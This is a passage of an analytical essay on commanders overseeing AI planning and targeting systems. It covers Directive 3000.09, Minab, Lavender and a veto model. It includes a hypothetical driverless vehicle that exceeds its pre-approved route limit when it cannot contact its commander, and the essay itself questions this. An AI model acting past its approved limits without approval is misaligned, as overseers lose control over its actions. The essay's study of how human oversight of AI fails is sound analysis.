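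Supporters of following the machine can fairly reply that the commander's judgement has the same weakness. She also learned from exercises and earlier wars, and her experience also becomes outdated when the enemy adapts. What matters is whether she or the system does better when both face something new. An army could get some evidence by running exercises in which the opposing side is free to change its tactics, then comparing the system's strange recommendations with what the staff would have done. A good record in such exercises would deserve much more deference than a high score against a scripted opponent.

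### Moving risk from some soldiers to others

Even a system that deserves this deference will make some soldiers less safe. Simpson argues that this happens almost every time a recommendation falls outside the range that humans would choose. Some people will be in less danger than under any ordinary plan, perhaps because they now belong to a larger formation, and others will nearly always be in more, though the total danger may still fall.

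Suppose the usual plan sends 40 infantry into the town, each with a 5 per cent chance of being killed, while the software's plan sends a tank crew of four, each with a 25 per cent chance. The software's plan reduces the expected number of deaths from two to one, but each crew member faces five times an infantryman's risk. Many commanders would accept that for a crucial bridge. Now suppose the software, which plans each day separately, picks the same crew three days running. Each of the four then has a 58 per cent chance of dying over the three days. An officer who knew the crew would probably have sent someone else by the third day.

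Under Simpson's duty of care, a commander may impose only the risk that the campaign requires. The software's plan may meet that test every time, but the test doesn't settle how to share the danger. Simpson sets a stricter limit for people outside the force, writing about autonomous weapons that an army must not protect its own soldiers by shifting risk to people who are not liable to attack. It would be odd to exempt a planning tool from this limit, since a plan that has a tank fire its main gun in a town can endanger the residents more than one that sends soldiers on foot.

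The commander can't weigh any of this if the screen shows only an instruction to send the tank. The people who commission the software can ask that it show who bears the added risk. They can also set a limit, before the campaign begins, on how much danger it may assign to a single crew.

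## The case for setting limits in advance and supervising

Some writers think people should make most of their judgements about military machines before the fighting starts, while they still have time to argue about the objectives, the boundaries and the acceptable risk. A general might, for example, cap the danger that planning software may assign to one crew, before anyone knows which crew or town the cap will affect. Once the fighting started, the machine would work within those limits, and operators would watch for malfunctions without judging each recommendation.

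The commander at the river has only minutes to decide, so she is poorly placed to work out how much risk a tank crew should bear. A month earlier, her superiors could have consulted lawyers, run trials and changed their minds.

### Choosing between errors before the fighting

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes this case in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. In Santoro's main example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. It may be harmless or full of explosives, and they have to judge it by how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. People who want a soldier to decide argue that nobody can write such cues down in advance. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build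 them into a model. If they aren't, Santoro argues, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

No rule will stop every bomb and spare every innocent driver. Suppose 100 white vans pass a checkpoint in a month and two carry bombs. Under a strict rule, soldiers might stop one bomb and hit no innocent vans, while under a looser rule they might stop both bombs and hit five. Choosing a rule means deciding how many innocent deaths are acceptable. If each lieutenant chooses for himself, a driver's chance of survival depends on who is on duty. Santoro thinks the choice belongs to the people who write doctrine and rules of engagement and who answer for them politically.

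Santoro would keep human operators but change their job to watching for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of attacks that drifts from what its designers expected, and stepping in when they see such signs.

That instruction is hard to apply in the river case, because the tank recommendation is itself an unexpected output. An operator who treated every surprise as a malfunction would have switched off AlphaGo at move 37. She would do better to watch the predictions she can check. If the system forecast that a convoy would arrive by noon and that a certain ridge was empty, and it was wrong about both, she has a reason, independent of her opinion of the tank plan, to suspend its advice.

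Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn, arguing that if a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive data, there is little reason to expect one operator under extreme time pressure to do better. That is often right, but it assumes an operator who knows no more than the machine and has almost no time. A commander with half an hour and a staff can find out more, so the argument is much stronger for the van than for the tank.

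### Mission command with a machine as the subordinate

Armies already exercise judgement in advance through mission command, in which a commander states her intent and leaves the method to her subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating capable machines in much the same way.

Their title is a reply to "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. They take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. They think this demands too much in war, because the enemy can jam the operator's radio link, and waiting for her loses the advantage of the machine's speed. Under "meaningful human command", she would tell the machine what to achieve and within what limits, and it would work out how. An earlier author, Devitt, introduced that term in 2023 and compared such orders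 to the care directives that patients write before they become too ill to decide.

Hepworth and colleagues compare machines with six principles that recur in Western doctrine: mutual trust, shared understanding, a clear commander's intent, orders that leave the method open, disciplined initiative (acting independently within the commander's intent) and the acceptance of risk. They conclude that a machine can satisfy all of them except mutual trust, though some only in a limited sense. Trust between soldiers is mutual and grows out of shared experience. A commander can gain confidence in a reliable machine, but the machine can't trust her in return.

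Their verdict on shared understanding looks generous. They acknowledge that researchers have measured only how well people understand the machine, and that nobody has measured or even defined the machine's understanding of the mission. This gap is serious because mission orders can be short only when the subordinate already knows a great deal. A captain ordered to hold a bridge, for example, doesn't need to be told not to destroy the hospital beside it.

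Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander puts the soldier in a driverless vehicle and picks one of the three routes it proposes. She instructs it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Slowing down to raise less dust adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so the vehicle sends her a short message and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

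A sensible human driver would have done the same, and Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working well. But the detour went beyond what the commander had approved, and when she didn't answer, her silence counted as approval. That was right for a dying passenger, but it would be alarming in an armed vehicle. Whoever sets a limit in advance also has to decide what the machine should do when it reaches the limit and can't contact anyone.

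### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, a weapon must break off an attack or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

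The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, which roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, though some are "operator-supervised", which puts a human on the loop.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not define the phrase, and according to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The phrase doesn't require a human in the loop, although even officials have thought it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an American colonel who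 claimed in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this. Santoro thinks the directive leaves room for judgement at the design stage but in practice has encouraged the armed forces to rely on a last-minute human override.

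The directive's main safeguard is an approval process that starts well before any battle. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. At this stage, the officials must verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires new approval, which offers some protection against relying on an outdated record.

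Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, provided that they attack equipment such as incoming missiles and not people. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely once a war has begun, so the Pentagon may skip the review when it has the least time to correct a mistake.

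### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber operations. It does cover some software that gives advice. A semi-autonomous weapon may point out potential targets to an operator, rank the targets she has selected and time the shot, as long as she decides what to attack. Such a weapon has to meet the directive's standards for design and testing, but it doesn't need the three officials' approval.

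A program that proposes courses of action in a headquarters seems to fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon. Software that advises a corps where to send its tanks would therefore need none of the six senior signatures that the directive may require for a drone that chooses which radar to attack. The Maven Smart System is harder to classify, since it also sends firing orders to artillery units once a human has approved a target. Exempting advisory software makes sense if the commander can judge the advice properly, but that is in doubt when the recommendation is unconventional.

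### The 2026 revision and the Senate's proposals

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The update had to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals, so a machine presumably can't be a link in it. AI systems must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum separately ordered a policy on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover planning software that the directive leaves out.

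The deadline for the directive passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a revised version.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile added rules to its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would write the directive's approval process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

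NOTUS reports that another provision, which goes beyond weapons, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This could cover the tank recommendation, although the committee did not say what such judgement would involve. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and it is unclear whether these provisions survived the later stages.

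Officials and companies also disagree about who may set the limits. The Arms Control Association reports that in early 2026 the company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon retaliated. The June memorandum instructs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or block its use, which leaves the limits to the government. The Senate committee wanted a new command for robotics and autonomous systems that would write doctrine, among other tasks. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its planners now have deadlines to work out the details, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

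Whoever writes the limits, somebody has to check that the armed forces keep to them, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Senate committee wanted to put one office in charge of checking that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Outsiders can't easily judge the approval process either. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon declined in 2023 to discuss whether any particular weapon had gone through it. These failings would do the most damage in a force that had stopped checking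 individual decisions because it trusted earlier checks.

### British and Australian wording

The British formula, "appropriate human oversight", is about as vague as the American one. But "oversight" suggests watching a machine, while the American phrase "judgment over the use of force" suggests deciding what it does. According to The Cove, the Ministry of Defence has elsewhere described its aim as meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context.

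Australia's policy of March 2026 requires that military AI be lawful, follow a set of values and have controls in proportion to the risk. According to an article in The Cove, published Australian doctrine still sets no standard for a commander who acts on an AI system's recommendation. Australia also did not join the 42 states that supported meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

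### Limits on a plan nobody foresaw

Critics can object that people write limits only for plans they can imagine. Before the campaign, nobody at headquarters would have thought of a rule about a lone tank crossing a town to save a bridge. If headquarters had banned tanks from towns, it would have ruled out the brilliant plan along with the foolish ones.

The best reply is that people can forbid an outcome without predicting how a machine might cause it. Hepworth and colleagues want designers and soldiers to work together on the constraints and preferences that shape a machine's choices. They don't try to foresee those choices, which they think may be impossible. A general could permit any plan that keeps the chance of losing a tank below 10 per cent, keeps shells away from the hospital and leaves two companies in reserve. The lone tank might meet all these conditions even though nobody had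 thought of it.

But the software will often be used to estimate whether a plan stays within the limits. Suppose it calculates a 5 per cent chance that enemy infantry are in the town, and an 80 per cent chance that they would destroy the tank if they were. The risk of losing the tank is then 4 per cent, and the plan is within the general's limit. If the enemy has hidden its infantry from the drones and the real chance that they are in the town is 50 per cent, the risk is 40 per cent. The limit fails to stop the plan because the risk was checked using the same wrong estimate that the plan was based on.

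Limits are more reliable when they don't depend on the software's assessment of the enemy. A boundary on the map, a ban on certain ammunition or a cap on the number of vehicles works the same way whether or not the enemy is hiding. These limits are crude and will block some good plans, but they also contain the damage from bad ones. If the software can commit only four tanks without approval, a hidden enemy can destroy no more than those four.

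Even a concrete limit can become unclear during an operation. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is on its way to attack a formation of enemy tanks that an operator has selected. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the operator's decision covered only the formation.

Limits also don't settle which permitted plan to choose. If the software only gives advice, the commander at the river still has to decide between the tank and the infantry, and her doubt matters as much as before. If the software issues orders itself whenever a plan is within the limits, her superiors have decided in advance that her dislike of a plan is no reason to stop it. Before the tank reached the town, she would have to find evidence that the system was malfunctioning or that the tank was about to cross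 a limit.

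## The case that human approval is too weak a safeguard

A commander who approves each recommendation and an operator who watches for malfunctions can act on a problem only if they notice it. Some critics think people notice problems too rarely for either arrangement to be safe. On this view, the commander's right to refuse matters less than it seems, because she will approve most bad advice without seeing anything wrong with it. A military that accepts this has to restrict how it uses the machine.

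### Green's argument about government algorithms

A well-known version of the argument concerns civilian government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the software officials use, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of the policies forbid software from making decisions alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from its advice, or that their role in the decision be "meaningful".

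Green argues that people can't do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, as laboratory studies of automation bias also suggest, and they are poor at telling the two apart. Green adds that requiring human review does harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency that wants to adopt a doubtful program can point to the official who will review its output, and can blame that official when the program fails.

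Suppose an army's tests show that a planning program is wrong too often to run by itself. The general buys it anyway, because a commander must approve every order. The commander assumes the army wouldn't have bought a program that didn't work. The general and the commander are relying on each other, and nobody has checked whether the commander and the program together make good decisions.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a program, to show that software belongs in this kind of decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case. An army could meet part of this demand by planting errors in the software's advice during exercises and counting how many its commanders catch. Public review would be much harder, because the army would have to reveal how its software fails.

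Even if the argument is right, a reviewer who stops one bad strike in five is worth having, unless the army accepted a worse program or a faster pace because she was there. Green's evidence also comes from civilian settings. A commander has a staff to help her check a recommendation, which many civil servants lack, but she usually has less time.

The pace of targeting has risen sharply since Green wrote. The Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Many people shared the work, and analysts had prepared many of the targets years earlier. A single officer approving all of them without sleep would have had 86 seconds for each. Even if reviewers stay just as careful, more mistakes get through as the volume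 grows. If one proposed target in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, then at 100 targets a day one mistake gets through every two days. At 1,000 a day, five get through every day, and reviewers would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors to return to one every two days.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out a duty to take all feasible precautions to verify a target. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues that an army doesn't meet this duty merely by having a human decide if opaque or poorly tested software has filtered what that human sees. Commanders would have to verify the software as well as the target.

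### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not published the findings.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156, including 120 children.

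The best-supported claim is that the Americans used old data. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show it had been walled off since 2015 and that workers added separate entrances at about the same time. The official American target database still listed it as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

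Maven's part is less clear. Planners can use it to generate target lists from the database, sometimes with the help of a language model (Reader Supported News, *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed the people who had built the target lists over the years. Both accounts could be true. If Maven put the school on a list because the database labeled it a naval base, it passed on a human mistake without detecting it.

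It is also unclear what the human reviewers did. Albergotti reports that they would normally look over planned targets a day or two before a strike, but that with only outdated information they had "little reason to doubt" this one. Commanders can order vetting, an optional further check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did so in this case.

In July CNN reported a more serious allegation. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and two of them attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. In a letter to the defense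 secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns. The Los Angeles Times account suggests instead that the 2019 note never reached the commanders. Better connections between databases would help such a note reach them, but would not stop commanders from dismissing warnings on their screens.

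Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, received the inquiry's report in April, but it was still unpublished in late November. By early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented, while a US official said the inquiry was meant to replace the review.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the official database by itself.

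These changes would probably have helped with the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. They are less reassuring if, as CNN's sources say, the platform already had warnings and commanders bypassed them. Reviewers may also come to assume that somebody has checked any target without a flag.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an incorrect intelligence report. CNN revealed the episode in September 2026, citing four people familiar with it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst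 then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air before anyone stopped the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war". Nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding, but the risk was serious.

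CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Accounts differ on how the error was discovered. Schuler writes that officials found it when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, while *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, in The Jerusalem Post, says that an analyst at Special Operations Command found that AI had generated the report.

The officers who acted on the report may not have known they were relying on a chatbot, since its work reached them in a familiar format, and it is hard to be sceptical of software without knowing it was used. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the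 data came from.

Still, somebody did check, and the boarding did not go ahead. Interceptions take time to prepare, so people had a chance to look again, which they would not have had once a missile had landed.

### The disputed accounts of Lavender

The Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is harder to assess, because the two sides disagree about what the system is. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as an AI system that had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct before the army approved wide use of the lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described the human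 role as a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the military's records. The military could have had a rule requiring independent examination even if these officers spent 20 seconds on it, but the experience of six people may also not be typical of the whole force. If +972's figures are right, and the error rate in the sample held for everyone on the list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The episode would then be a warning to anyone who wants commanders to follow a system with a good record. The army would have measured the system's accuracy,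 judged it good enough and largely stopped checking individual cases, without publishing any comparison with how often its analysts erred by themselves.

### Failures in which nobody doubted

Unlike the commander at the river, the people giving approval in the three wartime cases reportedly had no doubt about the particular target, or had it very late. Nobody is known to have objected on the day to striking the school in Minab, and the reported complaint about Lavender is that officers barely looked. Minab is a less clear example, because an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and commanders may have dismissed general warnings about old data. Even so, a right to refuse would have done little good in any of these cases, because the people who held it saw no reason to use it.

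The machine-made proposals were all conventional. A naval base is an obvious target in a war with Iran, and a ship that seems to be carrying nuclear components is an obvious one to stop. By contrast, an officer would at least question the recommendation to send a tank into a town. The base and ship cases are therefore better evidence about routine targeting than about strange plans. They also suggest that a commander who checks only advice that looks odd will miss many of the worst errors.

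She might also stop being surprised. If the software produced several odd plans a day and most of them worked, she might soon examine the next one no more carefully than the reviewers at Minab examined a naval base.

### Proposals to restrict the machine

The most direct restriction is a ban on some uses. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The proposal covers only weapons, but a state could extend the idea to decision-support systems by forbidding software to nominate individual people for attack. Such a rule would ban Lavender as +972 describes it. It would not have prevented the attack on the school, because the Americans thought the building was military.

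A narrower restriction would make certain checks compulsory. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An army could require vetting for every target whose data are more than a year old, and build its software so that planners can't send the target forward until someone has vetted it, even if commanders are in a hurry.

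Other measures would slow targeting down. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes an American programme, begun in 2022, that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. A headquarters could also approve no more targets each day than its analysts can properly check, so that faster software would not automatically lead to more strikes.

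Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, puts less weight on whether a human or a machine decides. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### Human error and the cost of restraint

People who oppose such restrictions can point out that humans make the same mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. At Minab, people had failed for years to correct the database record, and planners working from it by hand might well have chosen the same building. Albergotti argues that AI could have found the school with an internet search.

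This is a good argument for using AI to check targets but a weaker one for using it to produce them faster, and an army can do the first without the second. There is also little public evidence so far that AI has made targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has improved a great deal since then.

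A harder objection to answer is that a force that limits itself may lose people and equipment to an enemy that doesn't. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that American officials value Maven's speed because it lets them hit Iranian forces again before they can recover. But speed did not win the war with Iran. American forces struck 13,000 targets in about a month, and by July Central Command's leader was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet fighting continued in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

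The harm done by delay also depends on the target. The buildings of a naval base can't move, so an attacker who spends a day checking them loses little except some surprise. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes. The tank plan at the river also has to be used quickly. A rule that someone must verify the data behind every machine-made plan before it is used would have done little harm at Minab, but at the river it would often mean sending the infantry.

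## When acting on doubt improves the outcome

People who hold these four positions disagree about whether a commander's doubt is evidence about the plan, whether anyone can resolve it in time, what should happen if nobody decides, and who is accountable for the result. Simple arithmetic shows how informative her doubt must be before she should act on it. The inputs to the river example are illustrative.

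### The condition for a useful veto

This analysis covers only the cases in which the machine's plan differs from the commander's. The machine's plan is better with probability q. Measured against her own plan, which scores zero, following the machine's plan gains G if it is better and loses L if it is worse. She doubts a fraction a of the machine's bad plans and a fraction b of its good ones.

If she always follows the machine, the average result is

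qG − (1 − q)L.

If she refuses every plan she doubts, it is

q(1 − b)G − (1 − q)(1 − a)L.

Her veto avoids losses worth (1 − q)aL and gives up gains worth qbG. It beats always following when the avoided losses exceed the lost gains, which means when

a/b > (q/(1 − q)) × (G/L).

The left side is how many times more likely the commander is to doubt a bad plan than a good one. A better machine raises the right side, so her doubt has to distinguish bad plans from good ones more reliably. A larger possible loss lowers the right side.

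Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting tumours on a mammogram, also applies to a commander judging a machine's recommendation. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) combines the theory with the harms and benefits of each outcome. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two things apart, from bias, the readiness to raise an alarm. Telling a commander to be more sceptical changes only her bias. To improve her sensitivity, the army would have to teach her what the software's bad plans look like.

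### The tank at the river

Suppose four in five of the machine's plans are better than the commander's, so q is 0.8. A good plan gains 1. A bad one loses a tank and its crew, which counts as a loss of 3. If she follows 100 such plans, she gains 80 and loses 60, an average net gain of 0.20 per plan.

Now suppose she doubts 60 per cent of the bad plans and 40 per cent of the good ones, and refuses every plan she doubts. She follows 48 good plans and 8 bad ones, for an average of 0.24. Her veto helps only slightly, because the ratio a/b is 1.5, not far above the 1.33 it has to exceed.

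If she mostly doubts whatever is unfamiliar, she might doubt 90 per cent of the bad plans and 85 per cent of the good ones. She then follows 12 good plans and 2 bad ones, and the average falls to 0.06. She loses 2 tanks, compared with 8 for the more discerning commander and 20 for one who always follows the machine. An inquiry that counted only lost tanks would rate her the best of the three, although her average is the worst.

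The commander might still do well by refusing only when her doubt is strong. If she strongly doubts 30 per cent of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones, vetoing only those plans yields 0.30. This works only if her stronger doubts are more accurate, which she can't assume.

A commander could even doubt good plans more often than bad ones, if the software's bad plans look ordinary and its best ones look strange. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a US general on an experiment in which some machine-made attack plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

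Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the same condition for equal gains and losses and apply it to seven sets of medical data. In one study, radiologists diagnosed knee scans, saw advice from a simulated AI and then gave a final answer. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they kept it in 91 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong and 84 per cent of those where it was right. The ratio of these figures, 1.08, was below the 1.27 they needed, and they ended up less accurate than the AI alone. For doctors diagnosing growths in the bowel, the figures were 64 and 23 per cent, a ratio of 2.7, which would be high enough even for the tank, but those doctors were already more accurate than their AI. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, their refusals did more harm than good.

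### What a referral is worth

The commander can refer a plan she doubts for a further check, perhaps by a patrol or a second staff, instead of immediately following or refusing it. Suppose the check rejects 80 per cent of the bad plans she doubts and 20 per cent of the good ones, and she follows whatever passes.

| Rule | Doubts 60% of bad plans, 40% of good | Doubts 90% of bad plans, 85% of good |
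|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refuse when in doubt | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Refer when in doubt, before costs | 0.424 | 0.496 |

The commander who doubts nearly everything unfamiliar gains most from referral. Out of 1,000 plans, she refers 860 and ends up following 664 good plans and 56 bad ones. Her difficulty telling good plans from bad does little harm because the check sorts the ones she refers.

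Checks take time and people, though. Her referrals add 0.296 per plan compared with always following, and she refers 86 per cent of plans, so referral improves the outcome if each check reduces the gain by less than about 0.34, or a third of what a good plan gains. At the river the loss comes mainly from delay, which wipes out everything the plan could gain if the enemy finishes digging in while a patrol looks at the town. The more discerning commander refers only 44 per cent of plans, and she gets the better result once each check reduces the gain by more than about 0.17.

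These figures hold only if the check's error rates are the same for doubted plans as for other plans, which may not be true. A second officer from the same school may dislike the same plans the commander dislikes. In the extreme case, he rejects everything she refers to him, and the result drops back to 0.06, minus whatever is lost by asking him. A check can also share the machine's errors. If it relies on the same drone pictures of an apparently empty town, it may approve every plan, which is equivalent to always following the machine after a delay.

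What she asks the checkers to look at also matters. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with AI assessments of scientific papers. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and found that human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's score about as well as human judgements on all ten. An aspect was worth checking if the AI's assessment left the human judgement uncertain and that judgement affected the score. The size of the disagreement between human and machine was a poor guide to which aspects to check. The human judgements came from existing reviews, so a live trial might go less well. By the same reasoning, the commander should not refer a plan just because it is very different from hers. She should ask the checkers whether enemy infantry are in the town, because the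 answer could change her decision.

### How little a test record can show

The result in the tank example depends heavily on q. If the machine's plan is better 70 per cent of the time instead of 80, always following the machine loses 0.20 per plan instead of gaining 0.20. An army would need a good estimate of q specifically for unconventional plans, and such plans are rare.

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend taking 3/n as the approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. A system that passes thirty tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of about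 10 per cent.

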